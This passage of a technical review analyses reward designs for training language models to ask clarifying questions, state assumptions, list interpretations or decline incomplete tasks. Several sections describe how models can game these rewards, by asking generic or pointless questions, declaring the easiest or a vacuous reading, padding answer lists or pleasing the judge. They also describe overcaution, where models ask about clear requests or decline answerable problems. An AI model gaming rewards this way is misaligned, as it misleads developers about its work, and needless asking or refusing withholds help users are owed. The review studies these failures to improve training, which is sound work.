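| Imitation of the ideal questioner | 0.938 | 86% | 48% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.926 | 66% | 25% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 56% |

Nearly all the improvement came from imitation, and GRPO on the task reward made the model slightly worse, mostly because it stopped asking too early. The decision to ask is also unusually easy in this setting, because the model sees a list of the objects the customer could mean, and a clear request has only one. More than 99% of BACE's decisions matched the rule of asking whenever more than one object was left. Imitation, however, needs an ideal questioner who knows the target object, while BACE's component learns from the outcome alone. Nobody trained a version with information gain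 as the reward, so the experiment shows only that a model can do well in this setting without that reward.

### Measuring information when nobody knows the goal

The rewards used by Deng and Li require the true goal or the correct answer for every training task. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) measures information without either. It has five language models answer a request, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all five agree. It then drafts three clarifying questions with invented user replies, has the five models answer again with each reply, and keeps the question that lowers the entropy most.

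With the customer file, three models might match on email and two on name and address, for an entropy of 0.67. If the reply brings all five to the same reading, the information gain is 0.67, even if the user didn't want that reading.

Yang and colleagues use this measure to choose about 10,000 training examples, and later use reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching them. When questions were not chosen by information gain, the share of the trained model's questions that asked about the right missing detail fell from 55% to 43% on one test and from 72% to 51% on another. Disagreement between models was a less reliable guide to whether a request needed a question at all. On 52% of the training requests, it conflicted with the judgment of a model that assessed the request's wording, and a third model decided.

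Kong and colleagues also avoid using the user's true goal, but in a different way. Their reward is how much more probable the user's reply makes the model's next action, compared with the same conversation with the reply "No information found". This reward also counts changes toward or away from the true goal. Suppose the user means name and address but answers "the usual way". The model's probability for the email reading rises from 0.7 to 0.95, and it writes that function. The reward is +0.31, but the information gain measured against the true goal, whose probability has dropped from 0.3 to 0.05, is −1.79.

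For this reason they keep the task result in the reward and give information more weight when all the attempts at a task have similar results. On the collaborative coding tasks, Qwen2.5-7B passed 24% of the hidden tests before training. It passed 29% after training with the information reward alone, 46% with the best method that used the task result without an information reward, and 53% with both rewards. The information reward was therefore useful when added to the task result but worked poorly as a replacement for it. This agrees with the CIGAsk experiment.

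### How the reward can mislead

A poor estimate of belief produces a poor reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that log-probabilities are often sensitive to typos and text length, and their REVOIR system uses explicit scores from models instead. In the sneaker example, the customer's redundant confirmation contained nothing false but still received a small negative reward, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the longer conversation.

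The estimate can also shift as the model trains. When Li and colleagues replaced the frozen scorer with the model in training, F1 on PACIFIC fell from 79.5 to 60.7, below the 74.4 that the model reached with no information reward. Deng and colleagues also used the model in training as the scorer, but their rewards rose steadily, so a frozen scorer isn't always necessary. A developer who goes without one should check that the reward still favors useful questions.

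Errors by the simulated user cause similar damage. When a 3B model replaced GPT-4o as the user, CIGAsk's F1 fell to 67.7. The 3B model gave the intended answer in only one of eight hand-checked conversations. When asked "Which expense?", for example, it named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. A good question that gets a wrong answer can earn a negative reward. A 7B simulated user answered correctly in all eight conversations, and F1 was 78.3, so the simulated user doesn't have to be a leading model.

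A simulated user that is too helpful can also teach a model to ask vague questions. In Deng and colleagues' early experiments, the simulated user answered any vague question by revealing the next part of the goal. The clarifier soon learned to ask repeatedly whether the user wanted to add anything, which earned high rewards but would have tired a real customer. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user that answers such questions with "No, that's all." Kong and colleagues looked for the same habit and found that 59% of their highest-scoring turns were targeted questions and 12% were generic ones. Generic questions became much more common when the information reward had a fixed weight.

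Even when belief is estimated perfectly, a model can be rewarded for information that doesn't change what it writes. Suppose the customer request has a third, unlikely reading, a match on phone number, and the user means that one. An answer that raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.25 earns ln(0.25/0.05) = 1.61, more than the 1.15 for the decisive answer in the first example. But if the email reading is still the most likely, the model writes the same wrong function it would have written without the answer. By itself the answer doesn't help the user, though it might if the model then asked a second question.

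An important question can also earn too little reward. If a wrong guess would delete records from a live database, raising the probability of the right reading from 0.9 to 0.99 may be well worth interrupting the user, yet the reward is only 0.10. The formula has no term for the harm of a mistake or for the user's time. A developer can subtract a penalty for each question, but then has to decide how many units of log-probability to subtract for each minute of the user's time.

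A question's value also depends on when it is asked. In one of Deng and colleagues' airline tasks, a customer wanted a better cabin for up to $600, and it was unclear whether that limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The clarifier asked, and the customer's answer settled the matter, but the agent had already bought the upgrade.

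## Can questions be rewarded against a list of what is missing?

A researcher who builds a training task by removing information from it knows exactly what the model needs to ask for. The researcher can list the missing items, and a judge, usually another language model, can reward questions that target one of them. The judge can check questions against this list much as a programmer checks code against unit tests. Unlike a reward based on information gain, this reward doesn't depend on an estimate of the model's beliefs.

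For the customer file, the list might have two entries:

- what makes two rows the same customer (the same email address)
- which row of a pair to keep (the earlier one)

If the model asks whether a duplicate means the same email address or the same name and postal address, it gets a reward and the answer. If it asks whether the customers are businesses or households, it gets no reward or a small penalty. A bug in the finished function doesn't change the reward for either question. But the judge rewards only questions about items on the list. If the list's author never thought about capital letters, a model that asks whether they matter in an email address will go unrewarded or be penalized for a sensible question.

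### The HIL-BENCH reward

Trinh and colleagues used the blockers they had planted in HIL-BENCH for training as well as testing. Each entry on their list describes the gap and gives the exact answer and several ways an agent might ask about it. Llama 3.3 70B compares the agent's questions with these entries. When the researchers checked its decisions against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

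The reward has three parts:

- +0.3 for a question that targets a blocker
- −0.1 for a question that is irrelevant or repeats one already resolved
- at the end, the share of the task's blockers that the agent found, from 0 to 1

An agent that finds three of four blockers with five questions earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45, whether or not it then completes the task.

With four blockers left to find, a question that hits one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a miss costs 0.1. If p is the chance of a hit, asking pays when

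0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.1 / 0.65 ≈ 0.15

The threshold stays at about 15% as the agent works through the four blockers, because each new one adds a quarter to the final reward. After the last one, every further question incurs a penalty of 0.1.

Trinh and colleagues set the final reward to zero if the agent finds no blockers, and they argue that this keeps it from learning to avoid questions. But the rule changes nothing, because the share of blockers found is already zero in that case. An agent whose questions find a blocker 10% of the time loses 0.035 per question on average, while an agent that never asks scores 0. Training would therefore push the first agent towards not asking. Even a penalty of 1 for finding nothing would only lower the success rate at which a single question is worth asking to about 6%.

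The reward is lenient toward an agent that asks reasonably well. An agent that needs 20 questions to find all four blockers earns 1.2 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.6, slightly more than the 0.55 earned by an agent that finds one blocker with one question. Ask-F1, the benchmark's combined score for precision and recall, gives the first agent 33% and the second 40%. Trinh and colleagues designed the reward as a stand-in for Ask-F1 that gives feedback after every question, but it penalizes excess questions less.

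### What the training achieved

The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, once on 120 database tasks and once on 120 software tasks. They tested each version on 30 held-out tasks of each kind. The table shows Ask-F1.

| Test tasks | Untrained | Trained on the other kind of task | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% |

After training on the same kind of task, the model passed 24% of database tasks in at least one of three attempts, up from 11%, and 7% of software tasks, up from 1%. With 30 test tasks of each kind, that is about four more database tasks and two more software tasks. The improvement in asking is measured on more data, since each task has several blockers. The untrained model evidently asked about blockers often enough that training did not teach it to stop asking.

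Trinh and colleagues conclude from the middle column that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone, rather than patterns specific to databases or code. But training on the other kind of task produced less than half the gain of training on the same kind, so much of what the model learned was specific to one kind of task. Even the part that transferred could be something simpler, such as a greater tendency to use the tool for asking questions.

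Greater readiness to ask can make a large difference by itself. *HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up by Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), changed only the instructions and tools of several coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, at first asked 0.5 questions per attempt and passed 7% of the tasks. When told that it must ask and would fail otherwise, it asked 4.7 and passed 53%. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, responded much less, and the best instructions for it raised its pass rate only from 3% to 15%. The training experiment did not compare the trained model with an untrained Qwen3 given instructions like these, so it can't show how much the reward adds to them.

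Leading models have since become much better at these tasks. When Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 24% of them. In early December 2026, the top model on the benchmark's leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0, passed 80%, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 77%. Some of the rise probably comes from changes to the test, because the leaderboard now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38%. The leaderboard doesn't describe how developers trained the newer models, so it is unclear whether any of them used a reward of this kind.

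### AskBench and the penalty for answering early

HIL-BENCH's list was expensive to make because trained annotators wrote it and each task went through five or six rounds of human review. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) uses a language model to write the list instead. The model takes an exam question with a known answer, removes or blurs some details and records what it changed. One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure, acute chest pain and a particular heart tracing. In the altered version, "a patient presents with chest pain", and the list includes his age, his medical history, the sudden onset and the details of the tracing.

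The researchers used this method to build AskBench, a benchmark with 400 altered questions from mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning, and another 400 in which the user confidently states something false. They also used it to produce training tasks. A judge model plays the user, decides which items each question targets and marks the final answer. The reward for each turn is

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
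|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks a question that targets nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the items | +0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of the items | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Unlike the HIL-BENCH reward, this one clearly discourages answering without asking. It could also make a model ask when it has no reason to. Suppose the original question is complete and the model is 90% sure of the answer. Taken literally, the table gives −2.0 for answering on the first of three turns. Asking two pointless questions and then giving the same answer scores −0.8 − 0.8 + 0.8 = −0.8, which is better. The formula also doesn't penalize asking about the same item twice.

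Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward. The table gives results on the 400 questions with missing details, where the models had up to three turns.

| Model | Correct answers | Got every listed item before answering | Asked again after getting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 21% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on missing details | 62% | 68% | 3% |
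| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on false claims | 62% | 81% | 14% |

Training made the model much more thorough, but its gain in correct answers is harder to interpret. The version trained on missing details improved from 33% to 62% on incomplete questions, but its average score on the original, complete exam questions also rose, from 56% to 74% across the four sources. The gap between complete and incomplete questions therefore shrank only from about 22 percentage points to 13.

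Some of the scores on complete questions are also hard to believe. Training raised the model's score on medical exam questions from 65% to 94%, and the version trained on false claims reached 99%. That version also scored 78% on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The untrained model scored 31% on it and GPT-4.1 scored 70%. A model with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to have learned so much science from practice at correcting users. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and marked the tests, so the trained models may have learned to write answers that it accepts. Zhao and colleagues checked for this on the incomplete questions. Three judges agreed on at least 96% of 50 final answers, and a different judge still ranked the trained model above the untrained one. The paper reports no such check for the complete exams.

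### CLARITI: asking what matters and what users know

Every blocker on the HIL-BENCH list has the same value. In a real bug report, some details matter more than others, and the person who filed it may not know all of them. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) builds both factors into the reward for CLARITI, a small model that asks questions on behalf of a coding agent. CLARITI reads a software issue and asks all its questions at once, and a simulated user answers them before the agent starts work.

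To find out what matters, the researchers sorted missing information into six categories and removed different combinations of them from real issues. Across 700 shortened issues, the agent's success rate fell from 44% to 24%. They then used Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among several factors according to what each one adds in different combinations, to estimate how strongly each category was linked to success. The resulting weights were

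| Category of information | Weight |
|---|---|
| What is going wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 |
| How to implement the fix | 0.184 |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 |
| Steps that reproduce the problem | 0.143 |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 |
| Outside references | 0.065 |

The researchers acknowledge that the order is only a rough guide because the margins of error overlap. They argue that the weights are necessary because the details most often missing are not the most important ones. In the paper's text, 65% of badly incomplete issues leave out the expected behaviour and 33% leave out the error information, but its table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, the most frequent omission is also the most important.

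The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that aren't repetitive or generic enough to suit any issue.
3. Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the full issue.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the categories that the questions ask about.

A set that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two gets no reward. Without this filter, a model could ask for facts it already has and receive full marks for answerability.

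Here, the full issue replaces a handwritten list. It is an imperfect record of what the user knows, since they may not have written everything down, but checking questions against it still penalises those the user couldn't answer. Someone who reports a bug can usually paste an error message but can't say in what order the program's internal components run.

The four scores are averages over the questions asked, so an extra question raises the reward only if its combined score is higher than the average of the others. This discourages the model from padding its list with weak questions. Averaging also means that this reward, unlike the final part of the HIL-BENCH reward, gives no credit for covering everything that is missing.

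Vijayvargiya and colleagues first trained Qwen3 8B to imitate 3,000 example sets of questions, then trained it with the reward on 1,000 more issues. They left the agent's success out of the reward because measuring it would have required a full run of the agent, with up to 30 steps, for every set of questions. The table shows the results on 250 shortened issues that were not used in training.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Questions the user could answer |
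|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | 22.4% | 0 | none asked |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI, no answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI, no relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Nobody asks, full issue given | 41.6% | 0 | none asked |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, since its 1.2-point lead is a difference of three issues. It recovered three-quarters of the performance the agent lost to missing information. Multiplying the last two columns gives roughly 1.1 answers per issue for CLARITI and 1.9 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's additional answers seem to have added little. Part of the reason is probably that 26% of CLARITI's questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

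Even so, nearly two-thirds of CLARITI's questions either couldn't be answered by the user or were already answered in the issue. GPT-5, which judged the test, is also a dated comparison.

The two versions that each lacked one of the scores both got about 0.85 answers per issue by the same multiplication, yet one solved 24% of the issues and the other 32%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the lower figure to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. That may be true, but the two versions' answerability differed by only five percentage points, so chance or the choice of topics may also have contributed.

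### Two earlier designs

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a looser reward, with no list of what is missing. A judge rates how relevant, clear and specific each question is, and the model earns further credit for putting its reasoning and question in the required format. On simulated travel and restaurant bookings, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 26% to 46%, and its conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Preference training with DPO on similar conversations did almost as well, at 45.7%, so the experiment is stronger evidence that practice in asking helps than that this reward is the best way to provide it. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward has no penalty for unnecessary questions and that their training and test conversations come from the same source.

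*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to professional writing, where no checker can mark the result as right or wrong. The researchers hid the recommended procedure and required format of each task. A question earned a reward of 1 if the simulated user would draw on at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. In the evaluation, the trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote the document. The documents met 65% of the hidden requirements, compared with 50% when the untrained model asked the questions. Three human judges compared 30 pairs of outputs. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and those of OpenAI's o3-mini 20% of the time.

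The judges were looking for questions that would inspire a brainstorming session rather than settle what the user wants. One of the trained model's questions to a teacher who wanted a maths plan begins "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which comes close to asking the teacher to do the model's job. The question can still earn full reward because a simulated user who has the hidden procedure will answer it.

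### How the designs compare

| Design | What earns reward | What limits over-asking | What the training data needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-BENCH | Each question that targets a blocker, and the share of blockers found | −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question | A handwritten list with answers and sample questions |
| AskBench | Questions that target listed items, and a correct final answer | −0.8 for a question that targets nothing, and a limit on turns | A reference answer, and a list written by a language model |
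| CLARITI | Questions that are new, specific, answerable and important | Averaging, so that a weak extra question lowers the score | Full and shortened versions of each issue, and importance weights |
| SpeakRL | The required format, and a judge's rating of the question | Nothing in the reward | Conversations with ambiguous requests |
| Proactive information gathering | Each question whose answer draws on a hidden sentence | A limit of five questions | Complete tasks with some sections hidden |

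Like Ask-F1 and information gain, these rewards do not account for the user's time or the harm of a wrong guess. A developer could add both to any of them, but CLARITI's weights are the only partial attempt so far.

The lists also contain mistakes. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 of their generated lists and judged 45 complete and 44 objective enough to check. When a list leaves out an item that matters, a good question about it counts as a wasted turn. Some lists include details that don't affect the answer, which teaches the model to ask for them. HIL-BENCH's human reviewers rejected blockers of that kind, and this review accounts for part of the benchmark's extra cost.

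### Do models learn to spot deleted details?

Nearly all of these tasks began as complete tasks from which someone removed information, so a model trained on them could do well without learning to recognise what a user has left out. It might learn that every request has a gap, so it should always ask. It might also learn to spot signs of a deletion, such as a mention of a heart tracing that the user never describes. Real users leave out details that they think are obvious or haven't thought about, and their requests may show no such signs.

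There is some evidence that models trained this way ask questions even when a request is clear. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on IN3, a set of requests that other researchers had labelled vague or clear. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered every clear request without asking a question. It did so for 62.5% of them after training on missing details, and for 50% after training on false claims. The published rates suggest that the test had only eight clear requests, so these would be five and four out of eight. Despite the small sample, the change is what one would expect when the rewarded training included no complete requests. Training on missing details also raised the share of vague requests that led to a question from 65% to 94%.

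HIL-BENCH can't reveal this habit because every task, including the held-out ones, has at least three blockers. A model that had simply learned to expect three to five gaps would improve on both database and software tasks, so the transfer between them doesn't rule the habit out. A fairly simple remedy is to train on clear requests too and penalise questions about them, as CIGAsk did, along with the mathematics experiment in which models learned to ask for a missing fact. The models trained in that experiment seldom asked about complete problems.

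It is harder to tell whether models learn to recognise deletions. The best evidence that they don't comes from CLARITI, which was trained and tested on issues from different software projects. DeepSeek-V3 shortened the training issues and GPT-5 the test issues, so CLARITI can't have relied on the habits of one editor. But both editors were language models cutting down complete reports, and their cuts may look alike. HIL-BENCH's rules also reduce the risk of models learning to spot deletions, since annotators could not leave visible placeholders and reviewers rejected gaps that would never arise in real work.

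Results from DialogGRPO, the method that maps out conversations before training, suggest the opposite. After training on requests with information removed, the model asked clarifying questions about most unclear requests of the same kind, but about only 16% of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, which people had typed into a search engine. The difference shows that success on artificially unclear requests can be a poor predictor of behaviour on naturally unclear ones. It doesn't prove that the model had learned to look for deletions, because factual questions differ from requests to an assistant in other ways, and many need no clarification.

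A better test would mix complete requests with ones that real people left incomplete. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had 112 software issues that experts rated as badly underspecified, but they used these to define their categories and tested CLARITI on shortened issues instead. Naturally incomplete requests are hard to use because they come with no record of what the requester meant. Conversations in which the requester later supplied the missing details, like the Upwork exchanges behind the freelance projects described earlier, could provide that record, at least for the details that someone eventually mentioned.

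## What can be rewarded instead of a question?

A clarifying question doesn't help when no one is there to answer it, as when an agent works overnight while its user sleeps or a model's output goes straight into another program. Instead of guessing silently, the model can state which interpretation of the request it chose, answer several interpretations, decline and name the missing fact, or search the files and records related to the task for that fact. A developer can score any of these from a single reply.

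### Crediting a declared reading

OpenAI's Model Spec advises models to note their assumptions, but a checker that only runs the code gives no credit for doing so. In software, an unstated assumption is also hard to find later. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who read the finished code can't easily separate their own assumptions from the agent's.

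A grader for the customer file could accept either reading of "duplicate" if the model declares it and carries it out correctly:

1. A judge model compares the declared reading with a list of acceptable ones.
2. The checker runs the tests for that reading. The email tests expect both of Ana's rows, and the name-and-address tests expect Ana's first row and Ben's.
3. The function earns credit only if it passes the tests for the reading the model declared.

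A function that matches on email would fail if the model said it matched on name and address. If the model declares nothing, the checker runs the tests for what the user meant, as before.

*TestJack*, the audit of coding benchmarks, similarly treats an ambiguous requirement as a defect in the prompt and doesn't count a failed test of that requirement against the attempt. This is fair to the model, but it gives the model no reason to mention which interpretation it chose.

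A declared reading that the user didn't mean should earn less than the right one, because the user has to correct it. If a correction costs k, the grader could give it 1 − k. With the earlier numbers (70% of users mean email, and the model codes either reading correctly 90% of the time), the average rewards are

| Reply | User meant email | User meant name and address | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
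| Email function, nothing declared | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Email function, reading declared | 0.9 | 0.9(1 − k) | 0.9 − 0.27k |

At k = 0.2, declaring the reading raises the average to about 0.85. Declaring earns nothing extra on a clear but hard task, where the list has only one reading, so this credit avoids the main problem with a fixed credit for asking. However, it depends on users reading the declaration. If they often overlook it, an unintended reading should earn much less than 1 − k.

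*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) proposes that a model answering database questions state its assumption and the alternative it set aside, and that the benchmark credit both if each matches its own reference answer. The models in that study could already compute both interpretations of most requests, but they seldom reported the second. Even the strongest, a Claude Sonnet model, left it out in four in ten of the cases where it could compute it. If this holds more widely, training mainly has to teach models to report alternative interpretations, which is probably easier than teaching models to find them. The paper doesn't test such training.

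### Training a model to give several answers

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B to report more than one interpretation of a question. With their method, IntentRL, the model reasons about what the user might mean and then writes up to five interpretations, each with its answer. Training requires only the correct answers to each question, which are easier to collect than interpretations because they emerge whenever annotators disagree.

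For database questions, a query counts as correct if running it returns the same result as a reference query. For questions about a passage of text, the score depends on how many words the answer shares with the reference. Each answer can match only one reference, so repeating an answer earns nothing. The reward depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

- ambiguous: recall = correct answers found / all correct answers
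- clear: precision = correct answers found / all answers given

For the customer request, the email function alone would earn 1/2, and both functions would earn 1. For a clear request, one right answer given with two wrong ones would earn 1/3.

The table shows how often each model found every correct answer to an ambiguous question, and what share of its answers to clear questions were right. The imitation model learned from the reference answers directly.

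| Questions and model | Ambiguous: found every answer | Clear: share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Database: untrained | 4% | 19% |
| Database: imitation | 59% | 75% |
| Database: IntentRL | 74% | 75% |
| Database: GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 16% | 54% |
| Passages: untrained | 46% | 41% |
| Passages: imitation | 20% | 71% |
| Passages: IntentRL | 61% | 41% |

GPT-5.4 had only a prompt, while the small model had practised on questions from the same collection. A second database collection, which IntentRL had not trained on, gives a fairer comparison. On this collection, IntentRL found every answer 49% of the time, compared with 38% for a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Its lead over that model was therefore 11 percentage points, down from 56 on the first collection. The imitation model scored only 9% on the new collection, so reinforcement learning seems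 to have taught something more general than the format of the answers.

The reward doesn't depend on the interpretations, so a model could pair a good query with an interpretation that misdescribes it. This seems to have been rare, since human annotators judged that the interpretation fitted its answer in 90% of the passage pairs and 92% of the database pairs they checked.

Saparina and Lapata also had the trained model ask a clarifying question and answer each reply from a simulated user. The model found every answer for 63% of the ambiguous database questions and 55% of the passage questions, fewer than when it listed the answers at once. The comparison favours listing, because they trained the model to list interpretations but not to ask about them. They did not test which format users prefer.

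### How a model could game these scores

A model that may choose its own reading can choose the one that is easiest to carry out. Suppose the email addresses in the customer file differ in capital letters and stray spaces, so that the model passes the email tests only 60% of the time but still passes the name-and-address tests 90% of the time. Email remains the likelier meaning, at 70%. The average rewards are then

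- declare email: 0.6 × (1 − 0.3k)
- declare name and address: 0.9 × (1 − 0.7k)

With full credit for either reading (k = 0), the model earns more reward by declaring the one that most users don't want. Declaring email earns more only if the discount for an unintended reading exceeds two-thirds, and a discount that large may greatly overstate the burden of a correction on the user.

A model could go further and declare that two rows are duplicates only if every field is identical. No two rows in the file are identical, so a function that returns the file unchanged would do exactly what the model declared. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which agents prove that their code meets a formal specification, faces this problem when the agent writes the specification itself. The proof checker can confirm that the code satisfies the specification, but not that the specification requires anything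 useful. A separate audit therefore has three judges vote on five properties, including whether the specification constrains enough of the behaviour and whether it reflects the issue faithfully. The specification passes only if a majority accepts all five. For the customer file, a list of acceptable readings written in advance would serve the same purpose, but it would reject any sensible reading that its author hadn't thought of.

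A model that can give several answers can also pad the list with useless ones. IntentRL's reward doesn't penalize a useless extra answer on an ambiguous question. On a clear question, a second answer lowers the reward from 1 to 1/2, but each further answer lowers it by less: a third takes it to 1/3, and a fifth takes it from 1/4 to 1/5. If the model has found a plausible second reading, adding it raises the expected reward whenever the question is more likely to be ambiguous than clear. Most training questions were ambiguous, because Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they made up three-quarters of the data.

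The passage results show the effect of that choice. About three in five of IntentRL's answers to clear questions matched nothing in the reference. The untrained model did just as badly, so the reward neither caused nor fixed the problem. Training on the original mix, in which most questions were clear, raised the share of right answers to 82%, but the model then found every answer to only 16% of the ambiguous questions.

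Some of the padding is easy to recognise. In one database example, four of the five interpretations expressed the same reading in slightly different code. On the passages, the model sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as an interpretation and "Unknown" as its answer. A few training references contain "Unknown" as an answer, and the model had learned to overuse it.

A developer can remove duplicate queries by comparing their results. CircleClar, Tang and colleagues' method described earlier, could remove unfounded readings, since it keeps an answer only if the model gives it again when asked a more specific question. This check made the lists more accurate in nearly all their tests and usually removed few correct answers, though it helped stronger models less. But it wouldn't remove a far-fetched reading that the model can carry out, such as matching customers by phone number.

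A penalty for each extra answer would discourage long lists. Suppose 70% of users mean email, 28% mean name and address and 2% mean phone number, and each answer after the first lowers the reward by 0.05. The second answer is worth listing because it adds 0.28 to the chance that the user finds what they want. The third adds only 0.02, so it should be left out. Saparina and Lapata defend their model's long lists by arguing that, in safety-critical uses, giving too many plausible readings is better than silently committing to a wrong one. That is a good argument for including the second answer, but a user who has to sort through five is doing part of the model's work.

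### Declining and naming what is missing

Listing possible readings of the question doesn't help the owner who asked how much prednisone to give her dog, because the dog could have almost any weight. Models tend to fill such gaps with a typical value. Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed this when they compared models' reasoning on incomplete problems with people's answers. People sometimes drew on their own situation, for example by naming their own country's leader when asked who the prime minister is. The models were more likely to estimate a missing number, such as how many students a campus commonly has, and use it in the calculation. Stating an assumption that the dog weighs 20 kilograms would be honest but dangerous, so the model should say that it needs the weight.

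In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang trained a small model to give replies of this kind. They exclude requests whose meaning is unclear and study problems that are clear but can't be solved from the information given. One asks for the value of x² + y but never defines y. The reward, apart from a point for following the required format, is

| Problem | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
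| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without the right explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", and correctly says what is missing | 1 |

This gives the model a reason to look for what is missing before it declines. Suppose the model would solve a problem half the time if the problem were answerable. If it can't name anything missing, declining has a higher expected reward than attempting an answer only when the model is more than 83% sure that the problem is unanswerable. If it can correctly name what is missing, that threshold drops to 60%.

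Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was first trained to imitate about 4,600 examples that DeepSeek-V3 had written for questions from AbstentionBench. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, that Song and colleagues had built to study the hallucination tax. A small verifier model compared each explanation with a reference. The table shows results on about 2,900 test questions, for which a stronger model, o4-mini, judged the explanations.

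| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| Imitation only | 55% | 17% | 52% | 37% |
| Both stages | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |
| Both stages, no reward for the explanation | 56% | 17% | 65% | 50% |
| Both stages, no penalty for declining answerable problems | 46% | 36% | 82% | 64% |
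| Reinforcement learning without imitation | 53% | 13% | 65% | 9% |
| Both stages, no unanswerable problems | 68% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, not trained this way | 79% | 9% | 52% | 47% |

Rewarding the explanation only slightly raised the share of refusals that correctly named the gap in an unanswerable problem, from 78% to 81%. The model learned to explain mostly by imitation. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage, it refused almost as often but rarely gave a useful explanation.

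In Liang, Zhai and Kang's experiments, learning to decline unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on answerable ones by about 10 percentage points, from the 67.5% reached by the same training without unanswerable problems. The trained model still beat the untrained one, and they conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable problems. A larger Qwen2.5 model, with 32 billion parameters, did better than the trained model without this training. Given five worked examples in its prompt, it identified what was missing in 60% of the unanswerable problems, compared with the trained model's 55%, and got 71% of the answerable ones right. Training may still be worthwhile for a developer who needs a 3-billion-parameter model.

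If the model declines the task and says what information is missing, the user can supply it when they return, but no work gets done until then. For the customer file, a function with a stated interpretation of "duplicate" would usually be more useful in the morning than a note that the word is unclear. Declining is better when any guess would almost certainly be wrong, or when a wrong guess could do harm before anyone sees it.

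### Working the requirement out from the project

Sometimes the user couldn't answer a question even if they were available. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that when a payment times out, the customer has usually been charged and only the response got lost. An agent that does what the owner asked will therefore charge customers twice. The owner needs each order to be charged exactly once, but they haven't seen the logs and don't know that retrying puts this at risk.

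The agent could ask how many times to retry, and the owner might say three. If every response got lost, the customer would pay four times. Even a sensible question, answered honestly, can't reveal a requirement that the owner doesn't know about. An agent that reads the payment records can find that requirement without asking anyone.

The researchers examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents to see how often this matters. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that these users added later. They counted requirements that could be inferred from error messages and results that appeared during the session, so the share that could be inferred from the project at the start may be lower. They had also already seen each requirement, which makes it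 look easier to infer.

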